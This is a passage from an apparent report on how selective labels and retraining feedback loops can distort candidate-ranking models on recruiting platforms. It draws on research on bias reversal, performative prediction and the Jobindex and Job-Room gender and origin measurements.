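*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that overlap rarely holds when people make the selections, because experts find some cases so easy to reject that nobody ever selects them. More features also make overlap harder to achieve. Recruiters contact plenty of bookkeepers, but they may never have contacted a bookkeeper in a small town who wants part-time work after a long career break. Adding features to reduce hidden information therefore leaves the model with no direct evidence about more kinds of candidates.

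Engineers can detect a lack of overlap from the data, unlike hidden information. The platform records whether recruiters contacted each person it showed them, so engineers can estimate the contact propensity for each kind of candidate and look for values near zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' decision as the outcome wherever the estimated chance of selection is very low, below 5% in their experiments. For the shop managers in the earlier example, whom recruiters contacted 1% of the time for bookkeeping jobs, this would mean labelling the uncontacted ones 0. Six positive replies would then no longer be enough for the model to recommend shop managers in general.

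The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, which is reasonable when recruiters assess shop managers but less so when they assess long-term unemployed bookkeepers. If every recruiter wrongly believes that these bookkeepers have lost their skills, the method turns this belief into training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the problem of shared misconceptions and biases for future work.

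### How bias against a group can raise its scores

It's natural to expect that a model trained on biased decisions will be biased in the same direction. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the opposite can happen. Their main example is police officers deciding which pedestrians to search, but they extend the argument to a hiring manager who holds one group to a higher standard. Applied to recruiters, it goes as follows:

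1. A recruiter uses x and u to judge how likely a candidate is to respond positively. This probability is m(x) + h, where m(x) is the average for people in the same group with the same recorded features, and h is the amount by which the hidden information raises or lowers it.
2. The recruiter contacts people from group A if m(x) + h is at least some threshold c. People from group B have to reach c + t, where t measures the bias against them.
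3. A contacted person from group B must therefore have a value of h of at least c + t − m(x).
4. A model trained only on contacted people learns m(x) plus the average h of those who passed the threshold.
5. A larger t excludes the people with the lowest h, so the average h of those who remain goes up or stays the same. Group B's scores rise with it, while group A's don't change.

Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. It requires a model trained only on the outcomes of selected people, a decision-maker with useful hidden information, and a bias that takes the form of a higher or lower threshold.

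In the running example, suppose the model has no data on readiness to change jobs. Recruiters contact 200 people from group A without considering readiness, and 60 respond positively. From group B, they contact only people who are ready to move, and 40 of those 100 respond positively. The contacts-only label then gives group A a score of 30% and group B a score of 40%, though the true rate is 30% in both. Of the 900 people in group B whom nobody contacted, only 260, or 29%, would respond positively, so a recruiter who starts messaging them because of their high scores will get fewer positive responses than the scores predict.

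The score rises as recruiters more strongly prefer ready people in group B. It's 30% if recruiters ignore readiness, 35% if they contact 15% of the ready people and 5% of the others, and 40% if they contact only ready people. Rambachan and Roth's theorem concerns this kind of comparison between degrees of bias. It doesn't imply that group B will score higher than group A, since group B's true response rate could be much lower.

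They also ran a simulation based on New York police records from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They trained models on the searched pedestrians' recorded features but withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop, which served as the hidden information. By treating some searches as if they hadn't happened, they created datasets with different degrees of bias against African Americans. In policing, bias means searching people on weaker suspicion, so the searched African Americans were less likely to be carrying contraband. As the bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population. Because the researchers built this bias into the data, the simulation shows that the mechanism works with realistic features, but not that actual police officers are biased in this way.

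*Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that a firm does better with a bias-reversing algorithm than with one trained to predict the human's decision, but only up to a certain level of prejudice in the training data. Beyond that level, the firm does better with the algorithm that predicts the human's decision. This is probably because stronger prejudice makes the bias-reversing algorithm overrate the disadvantaged group more, so the firm makes more mistakes when it follows the scores.

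### When the model inherits the bias

Bias reversal depends above all on the label. Rambachan and Roth prove that the model inherits the bias if engineers train it to predict the decision-maker's choice, or if they code the outcomes of unselected people as 0. In the running example, a model trained on the recruiter's choice would give group A a score of 20% and group B a score of 10%. With the all-impressions label, the scores would be 6% and 4%. Group B still scores lower because so few of its members were contacted, even though those who were contacted are unusually keen.

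LinkedIn's 2018 rankers, its Hiring Assistant and Randstad's model all learned at least partly from recruiters' choices in this way, so if recruiters set a higher threshold for some group, that group's scores would tend to be lower. Jobindex trained its model on candidates' feedback, so bias reversal is possible, but it would be weaker or absent if the company also added random people as negative examples.

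Reversal can also fail because biased people judge the outcome. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, warn that training on human judgements, such as managers' performance ratings or customers' ratings of workers, can build the judges' bias into the model. At a staffing agency, the client's response is a human judgement too. Suppose consultants put forward only exceptional people from group B, and an unprejudiced client would interview 40% of them. If prejudiced clients turn down half of that 40%, the recorded rate is 20%, and the model underrates group B.

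Candidates' own replies are less exposed to this problem because the recruiter doesn't decide them, but the recruiter still has some influence. Someone who ignores a careless template message might have answered one that showed the recruiter had read their CV. If recruiters take less trouble over messages to group B, its members will look less interested than they are.

Biased recruiters might be worse at judging people from group B, perhaps because they don't know the companies those people have worked for, rather than set a higher threshold for them. If recruiters can recognize who is ready to move in group A but have to guess in group B, the contacted people will respond positively at 40% in group A and 30% in group B. The model will then favour group A, though the groups are equally interested. Rambachan and Roth note that stereotypes or differences in how accurately decision-makers judge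 each group could lead to different conclusions from theirs.

Many models don't take group membership as an input, especially for characteristics such as race or gender. Bias reversal still occurs if the model can infer group membership from other features. Otherwise, the effect depends on whom the excluded people resemble. If recruiters' higher threshold mainly excludes people from group B whose CVs look like those of group A, it raises the average response rate among contacted people with such CVs. Most of those people belong to group A, so group A's scores may rise more than group B's.

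Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case where selection makes the disadvantaged group look worse than it is. A man in charge of hiring feels threatened by very competent women, so he hires women only if they interviewed below average. The interviews aren't in the data. If people who interview well also tend to do the job well, a model trained on the firm's employees will underestimate women compared with men with the same recorded qualifications. Kleinberg and colleagues also imagine a firm that does this deliberately, hiring its least productive minority applicants for a while to create a bad "track record" that will justify rejecting others.

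Something similar could happen in recruiting without any hostility. Recruiters with a contact target might turn to group B only when they run out of other people to message. If they run out mostly on unattractive jobs, and the data don't show what makes those jobs unattractive, group B will appear unlikely to respond.

The table shows how the running example changes depending on how recruiters choose whom to contact. In every row, 30% of the whole group would respond positively if contacted.

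| Whom recruiters contact | Contacts | Positive responses | Score from the contacts-only label | Score from the all-impressions label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ignoring readiness to move | 200 | 60 | 30% | 6% |
| Group B, ignoring readiness to move | 100 | 30 | 30% | 3% |
| Group B, only people ready to move | 100 | 40 | 40% | 4% |
| Group B, only people not ready to move | 100 | 20 | 20% | 2% |

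The all-impressions label puts group B below group A in every case, because recruiters contact half as many of group B's members. With the contacts-only label, group B can be below, level with or above group A.

### Why accuracy on contacted candidates says little about the rest

Engineers usually test a model on data that they held back from training. If the test data also contain only contacted people, the test can favour the less accurate model. Suppose recruiters contact only the ready people in group B, and engineers compare a model that scores the group at 40% with one that scores it at the true rate of 30%. The contacted people in the test data respond positively 40% of the time, as the first model predicts, so that model has the lower mean squared error, 0.24 compared with 0.25. If the engineers could test on everyone in group B, the second model would have the lower error, 0.21 compared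 with 0.22.

A lender has measured how far selected people can differ from the rest. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German company that granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of applicants accepted in the usual way. Some of this difference comes from features that the scoring model used, so hidden information doesn't explain all of it. Still, the accepted applicants' record would be a misleading guide to everyone who applies. Kozodoi and colleagues, using similar data on randomly approved loans, found that testing correction methods only on previously accepted customers gave misleading results.

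De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this problem using records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome is whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. The researchers changed some of the decisions and outcomes to simulate workers who correctly screened out many cases. A model trained only on investigated cases did not generalize to the cases these workers had confidently screened out, and the failure was visible only when the test data included those cases. With the real decisions, the model already gave low scores to the confidently screened-out cases, and adding them to the training data did not change its overall performance. Good results on selected cases therefore can't rule out a failure on other cases, although there isn't always one.

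The candidates who were never contacted matter most to a recruiting platform, because a new ranker is useful largely for finding good people whom recruiters would have overlooked. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new one is supposed to improve. The test data therefore contain no responses from the people recruiters overlooked.

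Checks for unfairness have the same weakness. In the example, a model that scores group A at 30% and group B at 40% matches the responses of contacted people in both groups, so an audit limited to those people would find nothing wrong. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this way of measuring disparities naive. The platform can still compare how often each group appears near the top of the rankings without knowing who would respond. But a difference in those rates doesn't show whether the groups differ in interest or the model's scores are wrong for one of them.

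### Finding the direction of the bias

Since the same prejudice can raise or lower a group's scores, researchers have to establish the direction of the bias separately for each platform. Selection may also have little effect on the gap between groups. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges are assigned to defendants almost at random and some release far more people than others. They extrapolated from the most lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone.

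A conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. Correcting for selection reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed this gap. Most of the gap came from the model's inputs, such as prior felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct.

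Arnold and colleagues suggest that their methods could be useful in hiring, but selection may have a larger effect there. The New York judges released 72% of defendants, so most defendants' outcomes were known. Jobindex recruiters contact only about a fifth of the people they view, so the people they don't contact could differ much more from those they do.

A platform can't determine the direction from its response rates. If contacted people in group B respond positively 40% of the time and those in group A 30%, recruiters may be holding group B to a higher standard, or group B may be more interested. The platform could find out by messaging a random sample of the people in group B whom recruiters passed over. In the running example, about 29 out of 100 would respond positively if the higher standard explained the difference, and about 40 if the whole group was more interested.

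## How retraining feeds the model's choices back into its data

In the examples so far, recruiters have seen equal numbers of people from groups A and B. That changes once a platform uses the model's scores to choose which candidates recruiters see. The scores then also determine whose responses can be used to train the next version of the model.

This feedback can affect the data in three ways. *Inheritance* means that a model reproduces past recruiters' selection patterns after one round of training. *Amplification* means that a pattern grows stronger over successive rounds of ranking and retraining. *Lock-in* means that recruiters no longer see some candidates, so new data can't correct an error about them.

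The running example already contains inheritance. In each group, 30% of people would respond positively, but the all-impressions label scores group A at 6% and group B at 3% because recruiters contact half as many people from group B. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (Wang, Saillet and colleagues, 2025) also examines inheritance, by training five standard algorithms on simulated recruitment records distorted by discrimination or by candidates' self-censorship. The algorithms' own choices never entered the records, so amplification and lock-in could not occur.

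### Three rules for filling the screen

Suppose the platform makes 2,000 impressions per round and then retrains the model. Recruiters go on contacting 20% of the people they see from group A and 10% from group B. Group A's share of the impressions then depends on how the platform turns scores into places on the screen:

| Round | Impressions follow estimated rates | Impressions follow the last round's positive responses | Recruiters see only the top of the list |
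|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 89% | 100% |

If impressions follow the estimated rates, group A's share of impressions rises to 6 / (6 + 3), or 67%. In round 2, recruiters see 1,333 people from group A and 667 from group B, contact 267 and 67 of them, and get 80 and 20 positive responses. These are again 6% and 3% of the people shown, so group A's share of impressions stays at 67%. Its share of contacts, however, rises from 67% to 80%, because the recruiters' preference now affects both who appears and who gets a message. The share of impressions stays constant only if the model divides positive responses by impressions and recruiters treat each person they see as they did before. With the contacts-only label, both groups would score 30% and group A's share of impressions would stay at 50%.

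If impressions are instead proportional to each group's positive responses in the previous round, the odds in favour of group A double each round, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1. After ten rounds of retraining, only about 2 of the 2,000 impressions go to group B. Keeping older records slows this down. If the counts accumulate from the first round, group A's share of impressions rises from 50% to 67%, 74% and 78%, and still approaches 100%.

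Engineers could create this second loop by accident. Suppose they train on everyone in the database and label anyone without a positive response as 0, including people no recruiter saw. Each group's label rate is then its number of positive responses divided by its size. Since the group's size hardly changes, its score rises and falls with the number of positive responses. Adding many random people as negative examples has a similar effect, and a feature such as the number of recruiter messages a candidate has accepted might too.

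Recruiters usually work only part of the way down a sorted list. If they see only the top 100 and the model scores people only by group, group A takes every place after the first retraining. Scoring people individually may not help group B much. Suppose interest ranges evenly from 10% to 50% in both groups, and the model predicts each person's interest exactly. The most interested person in group B scores 10% × 50%, or 5%, and 625 of the 1,000 people in group A score higher. Group B therefore produces no further labels, and if recruiters later became willing to contact both groups equally, the platform wouldn't find out. This result depends on a strict cut-off, enough people in group A to fill the list, and no other way for recruiters to see group B.

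Lock-in can happen even with an unbiased label. Under the contacts-only label, group B's estimate rests on so few contacts that it could easily come out at 25% instead of 30%. Group B would then drop off the list and produce no responses to correct the estimate, so the underestimate could last indefinitely. An overestimate, such as one for group A, tends to correct itself because recruiters contact more of the group's members and the new responses bring the estimate down.

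### How small differences run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a loop that works like the one with accumulated counts. They represented the crimes recorded in two neighbourhoods as red and black balls in an urn. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which neighbourhood the only police officer visits. The drawn ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

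When the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California. Estimated drug use in two regions justified sending 56.7% of the police to the first, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. On a recruiting platform that works like this, the effects of past discrimination could persist after recruiters stop discriminating. Suppose the first round produced 60 positive responses for group A and 30 for group B, and recruiters treated the groups identically from then on. Group A's share of impressions would still settle at around 67%, most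 likely between 57% and 76%. If the model divided positive responses by impressions instead, the share would return to 50% as new records replaced the old ones.

The urn model tracks only counts, whereas candidate rankers use many features. LinkedIn's 2018 rankers also learned from people whom recruiters saw but didn't contact, which makes their labels more like rates. The urn model therefore fits recruiting well only where the labels or features behave like counts.

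### When retraining settles down

Some loops reach a point where retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out conditions under which this happens. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that results from using that model. Retraining chooses

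θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

where the loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

In Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be positive (a property called strong convexity). The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change, and ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters. If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge.

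One of their examples, a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, can be adapted to recruiters who trust the scores. Suppose recruiters' own preferences contribute 3 percentage points to the difference between the groups' label rates each round, and each point of difference between the groups' scores adds another half a point to the next round's difference. The difference then grows from 3 points to 4.5, 5.25 and 5.6, and approaches 3 / (1 − 0.5), or 6 points, twice the original difference. If each point of difference added a full point instead, the difference would reach 9 points by the third round, with group A at 9% and group B at zero.

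A model can be stable without being good. In the running example, the 67% share is stable after one retraining and the model predicts its own labels accurately, but two equally interested groups get unequal exposure. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are often close to optimal, but "optimal" here means having the lowest prediction error on the data the model produces, which does not measure whether the platform is finding the best candidates. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in practice, engineers stop retraining once the updates become small enough. The updates would look equally small whether the platform had stabilised at 67% or at 50%.

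Recruiting platforms often don't meet the theorem's conditions. Neural-network rankers generally don't have strongly convex losses. A cut-off also makes the data extremely sensitive to the model, since raising group B's score from 5.9% to 6.1% could take the group from no places on the list to all of them. The rankings might then alternate. If the top group gets so many messages that it stops replying, the next retraining could put the other group on top, and the one after that could reverse the order again.

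Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami found in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when the model trains on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Keeping old logs in the training data could therefore prevent this kind of alternation, but it wouldn't make the stable point fairer.

### Narrowing without a change in preferences

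Amplification can occur even when people's preferences stay the same. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences, who chose items based on those preferences and each item's rank. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as attractive as the top item to be chosen over it.

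The researchers compared a recommender trained once with one retrained at every step. They measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, relative to the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the choices became slightly too similar and then recovered. With repeated retraining, the choices kept becoming more similar without users getting better items. The users who gained least from the recommendations also tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of their most similar user.

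In recruiting, the users would be recruiters and the items candidates. Recruiters filling different jobs would increasingly message the same people. This could do more harm than it does with films, because any number of people can watch a film but a candidate can usually take only one job. Chaney and colleagues' users also already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them. Recruiters who shortlist from a summary know much less about each candidate, so they probably rely more on the ranking.

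The narrowing may be hard for any one recruiter to notice. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that, in online retail, the loop broadened what individual customers bought while generally concentrating total purchases on fewer products. Individual recruiters could similarly see more varied candidates while the platform's messages went to fewer people overall.

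Preferences may also shift in response to what people see. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled a user whose interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the item is shown but not clicked. They call the process degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In simulations with 100 items, five of them shown at a time, every system except random selection quickly narrowed to about five items. More accurate predictions could make this narrowing worse, because a system given the user's current interests kept choosing the items most likely to reinforce them. Random selection also led to degeneration, but slowly.

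This result applies to recruiting only if recruiters' tastes change with the candidates they see. A recruiter who sees only candidates titled "bookkeeper" might come to regard an accounts assistant as an odd choice. That's plausible, but recruiters must also meet employers' requirements, which should limit how far their tastes drift.

### When the firm judges familiar groups better

Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, study a loop specific to hiring, in which a firm becomes better at judging applicants from groups it has recently hired from. Skill follows a standard normal distribution in every group. The firm observes each applicant's skill plus random noise with variance σ², and its best guess of the skill is the observation divided by 1 + σ². It hires everyone whose guessed skill exceeds a threshold τ, so the share it hires is

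q = P(Z > τ√(1 + σ²))

where Z is a standard normal variable. With τ = 1, the firm hires 16% of a group it can judge perfectly, 8% if σ² is 1, and 2% if σ² is 3. Noise pulls every guess towards the average, and the firm doesn't hire average people.

In the next round, the noise variance is 1 / (Pq)^b, where P is the size of the group, q is its hiring rate, and b is a positive constant. Hiring fewer people from a group this year therefore makes its applicants harder to judge next year. If τ isn't too high, the hiring rate settles at a positive value when the initial noise is below a critical level, and falls to zero when it is above that level. A small initial difference in how well the firm can judge two equally skilled groups can therefore leave one with a positive hiring rate and the other with none. Smaller groups need a lower initial noise to avoid zero, and have a lower hiring rate even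 when they avoid it. When two groups compete for few enough places, the smaller one can end up with no hires even if both started with the same hiring rate.

Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated a firm that retrains a model on the people it hires. In each of 100 rounds, the firm scored 5,000 applicants on ten features, observed the true skill of those it hired, and fitted a new linear regression to them. The hiring threshold was set so that a firm with perfect knowledge would hire 30% of applicants. Every run ended with the firm hiring either nobody or between 20.0% and 25.1% of applicants, and a larger initial dataset made hiring nobody less likely. The result depends heavily on regularization, a standard technique for shrinking a model's estimates towards zero when there is little data.

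Recruiting partly fits this model. Recruiters contact a minority of the people they see, so they often don't contact a candidate whose predicted quality is close to the average. Labour markets also change, which makes old data less useful. But contacts are much more common than hires, so a platform gets far more labels than the firm in Baek and Makhdoumi's model. A ranker can also use data from one group to make predictions about another. Baek and Makhdoumi show that if something like this keeps the noise below the critical level, hiring no longer falls to zero. The danger is therefore greatest for small groups whose responses are hard to predict from everyone else's, which might include bookkeepers returning from long career breaks.

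Their model also implies that a large, brief increase in hiring from an excluded group can work better than a mild, prolonged one. Once the noise falls below the critical level, the group's hiring rate sustains itself. A smaller increase has no lasting effect, no matter how long the firm continues it.

### The routes back into the data

A ranking can affect later data in more than one way. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 papers and distinguishes five kinds of loop by which part of the system each decision changes. The examples below apply these categories to recruiting.

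| Loop | What the ranking changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ML model | Whose outcomes enter the training data | A candidate whom no recruiter sees adds no label |
| Sampling | Who is in the pool | A candidate who gets no messages takes their CV offline |
| Individual | The candidate's actual abilities or interests | A candidate gets a job through the platform and gains experience |
| Feature | The information recorded about the candidate | A candidate rewrites their profile to rank higher |
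| Outcome | The response that becomes the label | A recruiter writes a more careful message to a top-ranked candidate |

The loops in the running example mainly pass through the ML model's training data. Recruiters' trust in the scores adds an outcome loop, because they are more likely to contact a candidate with a high score, which raises the chance of a positive label. These loops can operate together, so a platform might correct its training data perfectly and still lose the candidates who had already given up on it.

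Some loops reduce bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest, but it kept updating each user's record with accurate observations until the error disappeared. A candidate's record of replies could correct a wrong initial estimate in the same way, provided recruiters contacted them often enough. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) summarises a simulation of a public employment service that used a model to decide which jobseekers to help. The help improved people's skills, and inequality between two groups fell when the service used a biased model, though this somewhat undermined other long-term fairness goals.

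Pagan and colleagues also simulated a recommender that learned only from the people to whom it recommended an item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group that got most of the recommendations, but took much longer for the other group. Predictions for that group improved only because noise in the data occasionally pushed one of its members over the threshold for a recommendation; otherwise the group would have been excluded.

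Feature loops may become more common as candidates use language models to write their CVs. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated screening in 24 occupations. Five CVs with human-written summaries competed for four interviews against five with summaries written by the screening model. The paper suggests that repeated hiring cycles could lock applicants' CVs into the dominant model's style, but the simulation covered only one round of selection and did not test this prediction.

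### What weakens a loop

Recruiters' own searches weaken the loop by producing labels for people the model would have ranked too low. In the version of the running example where impressions follow the last round's positive responses, group A's share of the ranker's impressions would head towards 100% without manual searches. It would settle at 78% if half of all impressions came from manual searches that brought up both groups equally, and at 95% if only a tenth did. Ensign and colleagues similarly found that adding crimes reported by residents to those discovered by officers reduced the runaway effect but didn't remove it.

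The benefit depends on recruiters' searches being independent of the ranking, as some of those at Jobindex probably are. But a recruiter who has spent months reading the model's suggestions may start searching for similar candidates.

Adding new candidates does not reliably counteract the feedback loop. Jiang and colleagues found that a steadily growing pool of items could prevent degeneration if the system kept trying the new ones. But a ranker can score a new accounts assistant from the records of earlier ones, so a new person isn't necessarily a new kind of candidate. Chaney and colleagues added ten new items at every step and still found that retraining made users' choices too similar. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) simulates Timee, a Japanese platform for short-term work, and replaces a fixed fraction of workers each round. The simulation can therefore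 be used to study a recommender whose old records describe people who have left.

Changes in the jobs themselves can provide more information about candidates the model ranks low. An accounts assistant who ranks too low for bookkeeping jobs may reach the top of the list for payroll jobs, and her replies provide information about people like her. When bookkeepers are scarce, recruiters also have to look further down the list. Both changes help only if the model can apply what it learns from one job or market to another.

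Candidates' limited patience also weakens the loop. If people in group A receive so many messages that their positive response rate falls from 30% to 15%, their label rate falls to 20% × 15%, or 3%. That equals group B's rate, so the odds stop doubling. This would still be a poor outcome, because the platform would reach it by sending the people it ranked highest more messages than they will tolerate.

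### What strengthens a loop

Recruiters who trust the ranking search less for themselves and are more likely to contact whoever is at the top, and both effects strengthen the loop. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation with monthly retraining, represents the first effect by an adoption rate, the probability that a user chooses from the recommended list. In the calculation above, raising the adoption rate from 50% to 90% increased group A's eventual share from 78% to 95%. Improving the ranker may therefore strengthen the loop just by giving recruiters more reason to rely on it.

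Automated outreach can remove the original cause of the amplification. If software messages everyone on the list, recruiters no longer choose between the people on screen, so the label rate is 30% for both groups. But only people near the top of the ranking receive messages, which makes lock-in more likely. Automation can also shorten the time between a ranking and its labels, so the platform can go through more rounds in a year.

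Candidates who rarely hear from recruiters may stop checking their messages. If this happened in group B, its positive response rate might fall from 30% to 20%. Its label rate would then be 2%, and in the loop that follows positive responses, the odds in favour of group A would triple each round instead of doubling. The model's prediction that group B had become less responsive would be correct, but its own rankings would have helped cause the change.

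Others may leave. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform whose users left if they received no recommendation. The new users who replaced them were more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. The group that was less interested in the recommended item on average shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) points out that this kind of imbalance needn't begin with unfair treatment. On a recruiting platform, the people most likely to leave would be those who had heard nothing from recruiters. Their departure would barely show in the response data because they had hardly appeared in it.

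## What has been measured on working platforms

Most of the evidence for these feedback loops comes from calculations and simulations. On working platforms, researchers have measured individual steps: whom recruiters contact, whom a model recommends, and who appears near the top of search results.

### Whom recruiters contact

Some of the most detailed measurements of recruiters' choices come from Job-Room, a website where recruiters can search for people registered with the Swiss public employment service. Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler tracked recruiters' behaviour there click by click in *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms* (2021). The data cover over 450,000 searches between March and December 2017, according to *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*, a summary by the Swiss National Science Foundation. The searches brought up 16.9 million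 profiles, of which recruiters opened 3.4 million.

The researchers used machine learning to control for every relevant characteristic that recruiters could see on the site. In effect, they compared jobseekers who looked alike on screen except for their origin or gender. This gives a fairly direct estimate of how much recruiters' likelihood of contacting jobseekers differed between these groups. Hidden information is unlikely to distort the estimate much, because the researchers had the same information about each jobseeker as the recruiters did.

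Recruiters were 4–19% less likely to contact people from immigrant and minority ethnic groups than people from the majority, depending on their country of origin. The Immigration Policy Lab, a migration research centre, gives an average of 6.5% for immigrants. Women faced a 7% penalty in male-dominated professions, and men were at a disadvantage in female-dominated ones. The same researchers report in *How clicks on a job platform can reveal gender, ethnic, and racial bias* (2021) that discrimination against immigrants also varied with the time of day. A jobseeker's qualifications don't change between morning and afternoon, so some of this variation was probably unrelated to fit.

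These percentages are relative. If recruiters contact 20% of the majority jobseekers they see, they contact between 16.2% and 19.2% of similar people from the other groups. If 30% of the people contacted in every group respond positively, as in the running example, the positive rate under the all-impressions label would be 6% for the majority and between 4.9% and 5.8% for the other groups. This gap is much smaller than the two-to-one difference between groups A and B.

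Even so, some feedback loops could greatly widen a gap of this size. If the group with the 19% penalty starts with half the impressions and the platform allocates later impressions in proportion to the estimated rates, the group's share falls to 45% and stays there. If the platform instead allocates them in proportion to the last round's positive responses, the share falls to 11% after ten retrainings. With a 4% penalty, this second method would leave the share at 40% after ten retrainings.

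Hangartner and colleagues measured contacts, not replies, so their results don't show what a model would learn from reply labels that exist only for contacted candidates. Bias reversal could even lead such a model to overrate the groups that recruiters contact less often.

### Recruiters and the model at Jobindex

At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers compared recruiters' selections with the model's on the same platform. Their measure is

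ratio = (selections of women ÷ women with a CV online) / (selections of men ÷ men with a CV online)

A selection can mean that the model recommended a candidate, or that a recruiter viewed, opened or contacted one. If 1,000 women and 1,000 men have CVs online, and recruiters contact 80 of the women and 100 of the men, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means parity. Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio for each month and averaged it over the study's 27 months. They inferred a candidate's gender from the first name where Jobindex had no record of it. The trends were the same when they used only self-reported genders.

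They chose this measure partly because of 40 interviews with jobseekers, recruiters, employers and Jobindex staff, which Kaya and Bogers (2025) describe in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*. To find jobseekers to interview, they surveyed 246 people, of whom 74 said they had experienced unfair treatment while looking for work. These people most often suspected age as the cause, followed by gender. The 2026 study covers only gender, so it leaves out age, which may be the more common complaint.

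The model's list of 100 candidates had a ratio of 0.642. To simulate automatic outreach, Kaya and Bogers also took only the top of each list, with as many candidates as the recruiter had contacted for that job. This raised the ratio to 0.699. The table shows the ratios for the recruiters' own selections:

| Candidates | Recruiter ignored the list | Recruiter used the list: people on it | Recruiter used the list: later searches | Recruiter used the list: everyone |
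|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| Opened | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

Recruiters working alone contacted women at 81% of the rate for men, compared with 70% if Jobindex had messaged the model's top candidates. Recruiters who used the model's list and then ran their own searches came closest to parity, at 85%. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together produce fairer results than either does alone.

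The comparison between recruiters and the model is more convincing than the claim about combining them. The study is a quasi-experiment because recruiters chose when to use the list, so jobs were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, notes that habit and distrust of AI also limited use of the list at first.

The model's lists suggest that the two sets of jobs differed. For the jobs where recruiters used the list, the model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710. The average over all jobs was 0.699, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where recruiters ignored it. The ratio was therefore about 0.03 higher for jobs where recruiters used the list, before any recruiter acted. The difference between the two groups of recruiters was 0.041 (0.854 minus 0.813), although Kaya and Bogers give it as 0.063 in their text. Much of the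 apparent benefit of combining recruiters and the model could therefore come from the choice of jobs. But in both sets of jobs, recruiters contacted relatively more women than the top of the model's list contained.

The ratios also show that women were under-represented because fewer of them reached recruiters' screens. When recruiters worked alone, the ratio rose by a factor of 1.18, from 0.687 among the people they viewed to 0.813 among those they contacted, so they contacted the women they saw about 18% more often than the men. For people on the model's list, the figure is 22%. These are totals over all jobs, so part of this difference could come from women appearing more often in searches where recruiters contacted a larger share of everyone.

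If women and men reply positively at the same rate, an all-impressions label built from these records would score women higher than men on average. A label that counts positive responses among everyone in the database would score women lower, because they get fewer contacts for each CV online. The choice of label could therefore determine whether a retrained model reduces or reproduces the gap.

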